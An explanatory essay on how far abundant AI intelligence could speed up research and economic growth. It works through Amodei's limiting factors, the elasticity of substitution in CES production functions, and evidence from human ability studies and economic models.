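# Marginal returns to intelligence and the factors that limit AI-driven progress

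## Amodei's claim and the economics it borrows

The marginal return to intelligence is the extra output or progress from a little more intelligence, with everything else fixed. If machines made intelligence abundant, a research field would no longer lack good ideas or people able to work them out, but it would still be short of other things, such as laboratory time, measurements, trial patients and regulatory approval. The debate about artificial intelligence (AI) and growth is partly about how much faster progress would then be and what would limit it. Answers range from almost no change to a transformation within days.

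Dario Amodei gave the question its current wording in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and previously worked in biology and neuroscience. He called his predictions guesses and thought a group of specialists in biology, economics and other fields could write a much better version of the essay.

### Powerful AI and the two extremes

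Amodei's argument starts from a definition of "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, where "intelligence" means a general ability to solve problems. The model can do anything a remote worker can, including writing code, ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work on a task alone for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

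Even at the low end, one million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. Output would not necessarily rise by a similar proportion, and Amodei rejects two extreme views of how much it would rise.

Amodei rejects two extreme views. He disagrees that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days by improving itself and solving every scientific and practical problem, because someone still has to build the hardware and run the biological experiments, which takes time. He also rejects the view that real-world data and social factors already limit progress so much that intelligence beyond the human level would add very little. He says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would drastically speed up progress.

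The second reply is the weaker of the two, since it relies on cases Amodei can imagine and does not say how large the speed-up would be. His definition of powerful AI gives it some support. A common complaint in biology is that AI can analyze data but cannot produce better data. Powerful AI, by his definition, designs experiments and has people or robots carry them out, so the complaint does not apply to it directly, although the experiments would still take time to finish.

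### The vocabulary, in a bakery

Amodei thinks the truth lies somewhere between the extremes and differs by field, and he turns to economics for a way to talk about it. The terms are easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a bakery has one oven, which bakes 40 loaves an hour, and each baker can shape 20 loaves an hour. Bakers and ovens are *factors of production*, meaning inputs to output. The *production function* is the rule that says how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Here it is

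loaves per hour = min(20 × bakers, 40 × ovens),

where "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers.

The *marginal return* to bakers is the output one more baker adds while the oven stays the same. The first two bakers each add 20 loaves an hour, and the third adds none. From that point the oven is the *bottleneck*, and 40 loaves an hour is the *cap*, the most the bakery can make however many bakers it hires. Bakers and ovens are *complements*, so a second oven would make the third baker worth hiring. A machine that shapes dough is a *substitute* for a baker, because the bakery can use one in place of the other.

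Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from more pilots once it is out of planes. In a world with powerful AI, intelligence would be like the pilots, and he wants to know which other factors would limit progress the way a shortage of planes limits the air force.

A factor can be important even when its marginal return is low. A bakery may gain nothing from a third baker, but it can't make bread with no bakers at all. Similarly, intelligence may be important in a field even if extra intelligence would do little for it today.

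The other confusion is between diminishing returns and a cap on output. Suppose output grew with the square root of intelligence. Each extra unit of intelligence would add less than the one before, yet a hundredfold increase would still give ten times the output, and a ten-thousandfold increase a hundred times. Output would have no cap, unlike in the bakery. Amodei writes of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" and also expects factors other than intelligence to limit the effect of AI eventually. The second claim is stronger and needs its own support. In economists' models, whether it holds depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another.

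### Five limits, and ways around them

Amodei offers a list of five factors that limit intelligence or complement it, and calls the list a guess.

1. Speed of the outside world: cells, animals, hardware and people react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration.
2. Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists might not do drastically better.
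3. Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so even a huge increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
4. Constraints from humans: laws, trial requirements, habits and governments slow down or block things that work technically, and his examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit takes a minimum of energy.

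Amodei's list of limiting factors is looser than the economics behind it because some of the factors do not come in amounts. An air force can buy more planes and a physicist can pay for more data, but nobody can make the three-body problem less chaotic or raise the speed of light. These are features of the task, so they do not fit into a production function the way ovens do.

Economists usually separate a short run, in which some factors are fixed, from a long run, in which they can vary. The bakery has one oven this week and may have three next year. Amodei makes the same distinction but adds that intelligence helps to supply the missing factor. Researchers might use it to develop a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, build the bigger accelerator, or improve the clinical trial system. He therefore expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but less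 over time as it increasingly "routes around" them. In his view, some of these limits never disappear completely, and physical laws cannot be bypassed at all.

This is coherent but not yet a forecast, because it could explain slow progress by a bottleneck and fast progress by a way around it. Amodei recognizes the difficulty and calls the speed and order of these changes the key question. His most detailed answer is for biology, where he guesses at a rate of discovery at least ten times today's. He is less confident about economic growth and inequality, because the economy is more constrained by humans and has a lot of intrinsic complexity. He doubts, for instance, that an AI could centrally plan an entire economy.

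Tyler Cowen, an economist whom Amodei had named as someone who takes the pessimistic extreme seriously, replied the same month in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*. He quoted the passage on factors of production and did not dispute it. Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections and today's institutions and laws are stronger limits, though he did not put a number on their strength. The framework does not specify how strong each limit is, so the two can share it and still disagree about the pace of progress.

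### What Amodei has said since

Amodei returned to the argument several times in 2026, and his emphasis shifted. In his January essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated the full definition of powerful AI and again expected something like a century of progress in a decade. He had become more impatient with the idea that the limits would protect anyone, at least from job losses. He wrote that many firms will adopt AI slowly, but that this "merely" buys time. Physical work buys some time too, though he doubts it will be much, since AI would also speed up the development of robots. He allowed that many social consequences could arrive a few years after the technology.

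In January 2026 Amodei recalled having suggested in 2024 that the economy might grow by 10–20% a year, but the passage on growth in his 2024 essay is about developing countries. It describes 20% a year as a "dream scenario", with half coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. As a precedent, it cites the 10% growth of East Asian economies that were catching up with richer ones. Countries that are catching up can copy what already works elsewhere, which the richest countries mostly cannot do. Over ten years, growth of 10% a year multiplies an economy by 2.6 and growth of 20% multiplies it by 6.2, so it matters which countries the figure describes.

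Amodei restated the claim most fully in February, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He again took a position between two extremes. He said that AI capability grows exponentially and that AI spreads through the economy on a second exponential, which is fast, "but not infinitely fast". Companies have to get legal approval, pass security checks, rewrite old software and explain the purchase to their own managers. In 2024 he had listed people's unwillingness to change their habits as one of several constraints from humans, whereas he now described adoption as a separate curve.

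Patel was not convinced, and suggested that people blame slow adoption when the models simply cannot do the job yet. He argued that an AI should be easier to take on than a new employee because it can read a company's files in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. Yet employers worldwide pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, despite the difficulty of hiring them. Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Individual developers and young companies start using such products many months before large enterprises do, although a developer at a large enterprise can set them up just as easily. This is decent evidence that adoption takes time even when a product works, but it does not really address Patel's point about the jobs that nobody can hand over to AI yet. Amodei agreed that powerful AI had not arrived.

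Amodei's view of medicine also shifted in the same interview. In 2024 he treated medicine as unusually easy to deploy because, he argued, people generally use drugs once they exist. In February 2026 he asked how long it would take to get from a cure in the laboratory to a cure for everyone. He said that the COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach people and that the campaign against polio was still going fifty years after the vaccine. He called polio the hardest case and expected most things to spread more easily.

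In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed the human constraints as things to reform. A drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline in the United States and Europe, and he wrote that without reform AI would "jam or overload" the system. His first essay assumed a much shorter delay, about one year per drug, for treatments that work very well. A drug that entered a seven-year pipeline on the day powerful AI arrived would come out with most of a five-to-ten-year window gone. The medical part of the 2024 forecast therefore depends heavily on either the reforms or very effective drugs, and Amodei expects AI to help with both.

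The June essay also comes closest to revising the theory. In a 2024 footnote, Amodei assumed that AI would probably help build better AI, but that other factors would keep the effect smaller than people might imagine. In June 2026 he wrote that this loop "may supercharge" economic growth. The two statements can both be true, since a large effect can still be smaller than people imagine, but he clearly gives the loop more weight in the later one.

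In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he was asking for a slowdown, Louis Puel reported in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), and by early December he had asked again, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. Between the two requests, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. A slowdown would change when intelligence becomes abundant, but how much faster a field would progress after that would still depend on the limiting factors.

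### From a phrase to an estimate

When Amodei wrote the first essay, the closest economics he knew of was research on general purpose technologies and the intangible investments that complement them. Economists soon took up his phrase "marginal returns to intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) set out to quantify these returns with a model that applies to any research field, from cancer drugs to software design.

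Someone who wants a number for a particular field, or who wants to check another person's number, has to make a series of choices. Early ones carry through to everything after them, so it helps to take them in this order:

1. Choose a unit for intelligence, which could mean more copies, faster copies or smarter ones.
2. Choose a production function, the rule for how intelligence combines with the other inputs.
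3. Measure the share of the field's research tasks that AI can do.
4. Sort the five limits by how they act, since a delay, a missing input and a prohibition enter the calculation differently.
5. Count the waiting time that nobody can cut.
6. Test whether data or predictability runs out.
7. Allow for law, consent and adoption.
8. Judge which limits weaken over time, and how soon.
9. Apply the estimate to AI research itself, where the output feeds back into the supply of intelligence.
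10. Go from one field to the whole economy.
11. Check the result against past and present evidence.

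## Deciding what intelligence is measured in

To measure a marginal return, an economist has to know what counts as one more unit. Bakers and ovens are easy to count, but one more unit of intelligence could be a point on a test, another researcher or another thousand dollars of computing. Returns can look steady in one of these units and steeply diminishing in another, so anyone estimating them has to choose a unit first.

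### The same facts on two scales

Suppose a laboratory's researchers score x on an intelligence scale and make 10 discoveries a year for every point. Their output rises in a straight line with their score. If we instead give the same researchers a score of e^x, they make just as many discoveries, but their output is now 10 times the natural logarithm of their score.

| Score x | Score e^x | Discoveries a year | Gain per extra unit of x | Gain per extra unit of e^x |
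|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 7.4 | 20 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 30 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 40 | 10 | 0.3 |

Returns are constant on the x scale and fall to about a seventh on the other, and both scales are valid. The choice between them comes up in forecasting chaotic systems, where each extra unit of computing power helps very little but each tenfold increase helps about as much as the one before.

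A cap on discoveries stays the same when the scale for intelligence changes. If discoveries per year equal 40 × (1 − e^(−x)), where x is intelligence, they approach 40 but never pass it. Replacing e^x with z gives 40 × (1 − 1/z), which also approaches 40. Researchers keep the same ranking by achievement on both scales. The direction of complementarity also stays the same, so if a better microscope increases a smarter researcher's advantage on one scale, it does so on the other.

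Stretching one end of an intelligence scale more than the other changes the shape of the curve and the ratios between scores, so a claim that one mind is "twice as intelligent" as another may hold on one scale and fail on another. It usually changes the elasticity of substitution too, because that is defined using percentage changes in the inputs. A uniform change of units, such as converting dollars to cents, causes none of these problems. Amodei's phrase "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" therefore means little until someone specifies how intelligence is measured, but his claim that other factors will eventually limit progress can be true or false on any scale.

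Forecasting by date also removes the ambiguity. If x rises by one point a year, e^x multiplies by 2.7 a year, and both forecasters predict 10 more discoveries each year. They disagree only if they combine a curve on one scale with a growth rate from the other.

### Level, copies and speed

"More intelligence" can mean a higher level (a mind that solves harder problems), more copies (many minds at the same level) or greater speed (the same thinking in less time). Amodei defines powerful AI as having all three, with millions of copies of a mind smarter than a Nobel Prize winner running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on 2024 systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

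Amodei's own figures vary. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines 50 million such minds working at ten times human speed. Together they would do 500 million person-years of thinking a year, 50 times as much as one million copies at the same speed. Person-years also don't measure how capable each mind is, so a million geniuses and a million average graduates get the same total.

Ten copies of an AI model do as many hours of thinking as one copy running ten times as fast. The two arrangements are equally useful for ten separate literature reviews, and neither shortens the wait for cells to grow in an experiment. The fast copy is better for a long proof in which every line depends on the one before. It finishes in a tenth of the time a normal-speed copy would take, while ten normal-speed copies can divide little of the work.

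Many copies of a model can substitute for a more intelligent one when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose one copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof. If the attempts are independent, at least one of 1,000 copies finds it with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, and 3,000 copies raise that to 95%. Someone then checks the proofs and keeps one that works. But if a single copy has no chance, more copies won't help. Copies may also repeat the same mistake, in which case the attempts are not independent. And the answers to some questions, such as which research program to fund for the next ten years, are hard to check.

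In his argument about biology, Amodei switches between the number of copies and their level of intelligence. He writes that the most important discoveries could come ten times faster with "a lot more talented, creative researchers", but also that hundreds could be made if scientists were "smarter and better at making connections". His evidence is also mixed. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that level is important, but he thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so more copies might help too.

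### Four candidate units

Test scores are the most familiar unit and probably the least suitable. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) describes a nine-point scale on which the Finnish military grades conscripts, with borders meant to be half a standard deviation apart. The military kept the borders fixed for years while scores gradually rose, then apparently redrew them in 1996. The average grade fell from 5.87 to 5.17 in one year, even though average scores on every part of the test kept rising. Such a grade ranks people, but it can't show that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

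Terviö's main measure avoids the redrawn borders. He weights the parts of the test so that the total predicts later earnings as well as possible, a method called anchoring. A step on the scale then corresponds to a difference in predicted earnings, though anchoring the same test to patents might require different weights.

Measuring intelligence in human-equivalent researchers is convenient because many growth models already count researchers. But this unit treats greater ability as if it were a larger number of researchers. A machine that does the work of 1,000 average mathematicians might still be unable to prove what one exceptional mathematician could. The conversion rate also depends on the task, since a machine might read papers as fast as 10,000 people but be unable to handle a lab mouse.

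Jones compares machines and people by how much of a task they complete per dollar. Suppose a person analyzes two samples an hour and costs $50 an hour, while a machine analyzes 20 an hour and costs $5 an hour. The person completes 0.04 analyses per dollar and the machine completes 4, or 100 times as many. A research team gains by switching to the machine whenever this ratio is above 1. Because the unit has a true zero, it is meaningful to say that a machine completes twice as much per dollar as a person.

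But the ratio depends on prices. If wages double, the machine's advantage doubles, even though the machine is no smarter. Jones also assumes that people can do every research task, which excludes tasks that nobody could do at any price.

Combining many tasks into one number also requires choosing how to average them. If a machine is 100 times as productive as a person at half of its tasks and equal at the rest, the ordinary average is 50.5. Jones's index gives a figure between 2 and 10, because in his model weak performance on some tasks limits the gains from the others, so the weak tasks count for more. The figure is close to 2 when research needs the tasks in nearly fixed proportions. A claim that AI is "fifty times as good as a researcher" can therefore overstate its usefulness severalfold, even if every measurement behind it is correct.

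Compute, the last candidate, is the easiest to count. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, use "effective compute", which is the number of operations the hardware can perform, multiplied by the fraction in use and by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that doubles its chips and halves the computing each answer needs has four times as much effective compute. But compute is an input to intelligence, and Kording and Marinescu allow for each doubling to yield less than twice the intelligence. The same amount of compute can also be used for a larger model, more copies or faster answers, and the total does not show which. Capability indices, which some forecasters use for AI research, measure the level of intelligence more directly.

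Tasks per dollar looks like the best of the four for most fields, since it measures work done and has a meaningful zero. Anyone who uses it should still record level, copies and speed separately, and treat tasks beyond any person's ability as a separate question.

### An input or a technology

The unit does not settle where intelligence enters the calculation. It can enter as bakers do in the bakery, as one input among others, and then a single oven caps output at 40 loaves an hour. It can also enter as a *technology factor*, a multiplier A that raises the yield of every input at once:

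loaves per hour = A × min(20 × bakers, 40 × ovens).

With two bakers and one oven, the bakery makes 40 loaves when the productivity multiplier A is 1 and 400 when A is 10. Output has no cap as long as A can keep growing. Forecasters who make A proportional to intelligence therefore rule out a cap before looking at any evidence, while those who treat intelligence as an input that needs a fixed number of ovens assume there is a cap.

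Kording and Marinescu choose to treat intelligence as an input rather than as an overall technology factor. They reason that arms, excavators and other things that act on the world do the physical work, while intelligence reduces waste in that work, so once no waste remains, more intelligence adds nothing. This argument is convincing for a given oven, which bakes 40 loaves an hour however cleverly the bakers schedule it, but less convincing for research, because researchers may design a better oven.

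The two treatments can be combined. In Jones's model, intelligence is an input to research, and research determines how fast some outcome improves, such as productivity or survival with a disease. Other research inputs may cap the rate of improvement without capping the level. If research could raise productivity by at most 5% a year, the same bakers and ovens could still produce more than 11 times as much after 50 years.

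Amodei uses both ideas without separating them. He places intelligence beside land, labor and capital, which makes it an input, but when he writes of intelligence "routing around" the other factors, he is describing better technology. The two ideas are consistent if intelligence is treated as an input when considering a field's present methods and as technology when considering its future methods. An estimate then needs to allow for how long the new methods take to become available.

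### Returns within the human range

Most of the evidence on what a higher level of intelligence achieves comes from people, because they differ in ability but each exists as a single copy. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared about 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test with their later wages. Ability and pay were strongly related overall, but above €60,000 a year average ability leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the data covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

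This plateau is weak evidence of decreasing returns to intelligence, which is what Kording and Marinescu cite it for. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners are, but the return to intelligence depends on how much able people earn. Suppose 10% of 1,000 men of high ability and 2% of 10,000 men of average ability reach the best-paid jobs. The men of high ability are five times as likely to reach those jobs, but 200 of the 300 men in them have average ability.

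Terviö compared Finnish men's scores on military cognitive tests with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, and found no plateau in either direction. The top 1% of earners had an average cognitive score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings. Average earnings also rose with ability throughout, and somewhat faster near the top. This steepening is clearer in euros than in earnings ranks, so the choice of scale affects the curve here too.

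Terviö then extended the work to Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. They again found the steepest slopes at the top, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In 2023 Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. Wages may also leave out part of the return to ability. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (2023), Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström found that ability in Sweden predicts capital income almost three times as well as it predicts earnings from work.

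Research output bears more directly on the question than pay does. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest with six problems worth a total of 42 points. After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations. Over 11 points, or one standard deviation, this compounds to about a third more publications and nearly 60% more citations. Points on the harder problems were better predictors.

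The differences were larger for exceptional work. A gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics program. This ratio is imprecise because only roughly nine contestants (about 0.2%) won one. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) used a wider set of 126 scientific awards and found that one in 56 mathematics gold medalists won a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medalists.

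The same study found no prizes among contestants from the biology olympiad. That contest began only in 1990, which may explain part of the gap, but the informatics olympiad began only a year earlier and its contestants had won ten. Skill at solving problems on paper may matter less in a field that depends on experiments, or the biology contest may be a poorer test of talent.

Agarwal and Gaule also found signs of complementary factors. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries with the same score. Worse universities and a lack of money are plausible reasons, but Agarwal and Gaule could not rule out different career preferences or more intensive training for the contest.

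Long-run studies of gifted children support a similar conclusion. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 talented young Americans since 1971. Its researchers selected four of the five cohorts using the SAT, a college admission test, taken at about age 13. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* explains that an ordinary test for that age would have been too easy to separate the best from the good. A review of this literature, *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, reports no apparent threshold beyond which more aptitude stops helping.

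The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140, and most had respectable but not spectacular careers. This older study is often used to argue that extra ability brings less and less. Kording and Marinescu add that Terman tested and rejected two future Nobel Prize winners. The rejections show that the test was a noisy guide to achievement, but they don't show that the returns to ability diminish. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, also warn that a sample drawn only from the top of a distribution can hide a real link between ability and skill.

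On balance, the human evidence gives little support for the idea that returns to a higher level of intelligence disappear near the top of the human range, at least in mathematics. It is a poor guide to returns above that range, because the olympiad stops at 42 points and the Finnish scale at 9, so neither can measure a mind far beyond the best person's.

Prizes and top jobs are also limited in number. At most four people win a Fields Medal every four years, and that would still be true with a million more gold medalists, so a talented person's better odds come partly at the expense of others. Talented people also tend to attract good colleagues and equipment, and in a simple comparison the effect of these looks like the effect of ability. For both reasons, the data may overstate what extra intelligence would add to a whole field.

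They may also understate it, because a gifted mathematician can work seriously on only a few problems at a time, while the owner of an equally capable machine could run a copy on every open problem in the field.

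## Choosing how intelligence combines with other inputs

In the bakery, output was strictly limited by whichever was scarcer, bakers or ovens. Research is usually more flexible. A laboratory short of microscope time can plan its sessions more carefully, and one short of good planners can take more images and hope to catch something. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility and determines whether there is a limit to how far more intelligence alone can raise output.

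### The CES function

Economists define σ by how the mix of inputs responds to prices. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. If firms keep the same number of machines per worker whatever happens to wages, σ is 0.

Most of the models in this debate assume that σ is the same at every mix of inputs. The rule with this property is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, which the economist Robert Solow introduced in 1956. With intelligence I and one other input X, output Y is

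Y = [a × I^r + (1 − a) × X^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The calculation raises each input to the power r, takes a weighted average and then reverses the power. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a huge amount of intelligence adds almost nothing to the average and X sets the limit. When σ is above 1, r is positive and a huge amount of intelligence makes the average huge. Papers often report r in place of σ, usually under the name θ or ρ. An r of −1 is the same as a σ of 1/2.

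At σ = 0, the function becomes the bakery's "min" rule. At σ = 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, I^a × X^(1−a). As σ grows without limit, the function approaches an ordinary weighted average, in which either input can completely replace the other.

The table gives output when the two inputs have equal weights and X stays at 1.

| σ | I = 1 | I = 10 | I = 100 | I unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
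| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 (cap) |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no cap |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | no cap |

You can check the entry for σ = 1/2 and I = 10 by hand. Here r is −1, so the entry is 1 divided by the average of 1/10 and 1, which is 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.82.

### Diminishing returns without a cap

Extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in all four rows, but output has a cap only when σ is below 1. At σ = 1, output is the square root of intelligence, which grows without limit. At σ = 2, the gain from each extra unit of intelligence shrinks but never falls below 0.25.

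Amodei treats diminishing returns and a cap as the same claim, linking them with "In other words" in his footnote on AI that helps to build better AI. Diminishing returns imply a cap if σ is below 1, but not if σ is 1 or more. His air force example makes a cap look obvious because a pilot can't replace a plane at all, which is close to the extreme case of σ = 0. It is less clear whether a good theorist can partly make up for a missing experiment.

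A cap can also be too far away to matter. With the same equal weights and σ = 0.9, output can never exceed 512, but a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises it only to 7.5, not far from the 10 it would reach at σ = 1. Reaching half the cap would take more than seven billion times as much intelligence. At σ = 1/2, however, a ninefold increase is enough to reach 90% of the cap. Saying that other factors will "eventually" limit intelligence is therefore not very informative without a value for σ.

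### Two formulas for the cap

Nobody can look up the weight a for a real field, but accounts do show what a laboratory spends on each kind of work. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on analysis and $2 million on experiments, so analysis has a cost share s of 1/3. AI then makes analysis infinitely productive. If the laboratory had been spending its money sensibly and σ is below 1, the cap follows in three steps:

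1. Before the change, analysis contributes a fraction s of the sum inside the square brackets, and experiments contribute 1 − s.
2. Infinitely productive analysis contributes nothing to the sum, because r is negative. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of what it was.
3. Reversing the power r multiplies output by (1 − s)^(1/r), which is the same as **(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))**.

With s = 1/3 and σ = 1/2, output rises by a factor of 1.5.

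This assumes that the laboratory runs the same experiments as before. But analysis is now free, which leaves the laboratory with an extra $1 million. If it spends that money on experiments at the old prices, it can run 50% more of them, and output rises by another factor of 1/(1 − s), or 1.5. The total increase is then a factor of **(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))**, or 2.25.

The choice between these formulas explains why two papers report different caps for the same σ. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) keep the other inputs unchanged and get a cap of 1.5. Benjamin Jones lets a research team redistribute a fixed budget and gets 2.25. The first cap is on the size of the economy if AI takes over cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, while the second is on the speed of progress in a field if the machines and other non-labor inputs that take a third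 of its budget become infinitely productive.

Which formula to use depends on whether money can buy more of what is scarce. A small laboratory can probably hire more technicians at the going wage, so 2.25 is a reasonable estimate for it. If every laboratory in the field tries to do the same, wages rise and the gain is smaller. Astronomers who share one large telescope can't buy more nights until someone builds another, so 1.5 is closer for them. In an intermediate case, where the laboratory can usefully spend only half of the spare $1 million, it runs 25% more experiments and its output is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.25, or about 1.9.

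Spending the money saved on one input on the others raises output even when σ is 0. An air force that spends a third of its budget on pilots gains nothing from free pilots if it keeps the same number of planes. If it spends the savings on planes, it can fly 50% more of them. Cheaper intelligence would have this effect on any budget that now pays for thinking, but Amodei's example leaves it out.

### A physical sector and an intelligence sector

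Kording and Marinescu use the CES function to model a whole economy with two sectors. The physical sector includes all work that a person has to do on site, so surgery and classroom teaching belong to it even though they take a lot of thought. The intelligence sector includes all work that people could do remotely. Each sector combines its own capital with labor, and workers move between the sectors until wages are equal. Another CES function combines the output of the two sectors.

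This arrangement allows a different σ at each level. Within the intelligence sector, σ is 2.2, so AI and people are good substitutes. Between the sectors, σ is 0.6, so the sectors are complements. AI can therefore replace an analyst while making a builder more productive. People who argue over whether AI is a substitute or a complement may be talking about different levels.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, returns to intelligence saturate because physical output becomes the bottleneck. They give the example of a school, where AI could improve the teaching materials but a teacher still has to deliver them in a classroom. Physical output has a weight of 0.2 in the model. If each sector starts by producing one unit and physical output then stays fixed, the economy can grow to at most 0.2^(−1.5), or about 11, times its starting size.

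Displaced workers raise this ceiling somewhat by moving into physical jobs. In the model's baseline, 30% of workers are in the physical sector. If every worker ends up there with the same buildings and equipment, the baseline figures imply physical output rises by about 70%, and the ceiling rises in proportion. More equipment would raise it further.

Kording and Marinescu describe a second form of saturation, in which each additional unit of AI capital adds less intelligence. Their baseline raises AI capital to the power 0.94, so doubling it gives 1.92 times as much intelligence once AI does all the intelligence work. This slows the growth of intelligence but doesn't cap it. They call both effects "intelligence saturation", which blurs the same distinction that Amodei blurs.

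If the two sectors are substitutes, the cap on output disappears. Kording and Marinescu try a σ of 1.33. With physical output fixed at one unit, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would then multiply total output by 487, compared with 10.5 at their baseline σ of 0.6. In this simulation, AI capital doubles every two years and takes over all intelligence tasks within five years. Workers do worse at first, with wages falling before the takeover is complete. Wages then grow slowly but without limit, whereas with complements they eventually level off.

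The sectors would be substitutes only if virtual products could replace physical ones, as when a simulation replaces an animal experiment. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones and so raise σ. This is close to what Amodei means by routing around a limit. Amodei could therefore agree with them that physical work is the bottleneck today but disagree about how long it will remain one.

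The height of the cap is much less certain than the reasoning behind it. Kording and Marinescu chose the weight of 0.2 to illustrate wages that rise and then fall, and did not measure it. They also try weights of 0.1 and 0.35, which would put the cap at about 32 and 5. With the weight at 0.2, varying σ from 0.5 to 0.9, as they also do, raises the cap from 5 to nearly two million, which is too high to matter in practice.

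### Where estimates of σ come from

Kording and Marinescu write that nobody has directly measured σ between physical and intelligence work. They take their value of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labor in American manufacturing, using capital to represent the physical sector and labor to represent the intelligence sector.

Even for capital and labor, σ is hard to estimate. If wages and the number of machines per worker both rise over twenty years, firms may be replacing expensive workers, or engineers may have invented better machines. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) cites a 1978 proof that data on output, inputs and their returns over time can't separate these explanations. The paper instead compares factories in places with different wages. Factories in high-wage areas might also use different technology, so the paper relies on wage differences caused by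 something other than technology, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers.

Oberfield and Raval found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for individual factories and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The second range is higher because a rise in wages also helps factories that rely on machines win customers from those that rely on workers. σ therefore depends on how much of the economy it covers. It also depends on how much time people have to adjust. When Oberfield and Raval allowed for shifts in the available technology, σ came out between their original estimate and 1, which suggests that new methods bring it closer to 1, at least in manufacturing.

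Other estimates vary widely. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Three-quarters were between 0 and 1, and 21% were above 1. The average was 0.9 when each study counted equally, but this is probably too high, because researchers tend to discard negative estimates, which make no sense, and keep estimates that are too high by as much, which aren't obviously wrong. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to better methods lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6.

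Jones and Tonetti also use 0.3, for σ between tasks. They argue that estimates of σ between capital and labor are an upper bound on this number, because firms can respond to higher wages both by giving whole tasks to machines and by changing how much of each task they do.

All of this is indirect evidence about intelligence. Factory labor is a poor stand-in for it, since an assembly worker's job is largely physical and a factory's capital includes computers. The wage gaps between American towns are also tiny compared with a thousandfold fall in the cost of thinking, and σ may change over such a range. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives σ between AI and labor from the costs of automation rather than assuming it is fixed. Training a model costs the same however often a firm uses it, so AI's advantage depends on the scale of the task. Training a vision model may be worthwhile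 for a factory that inspects a million parts a year but not for a workshop that inspects a hundred.

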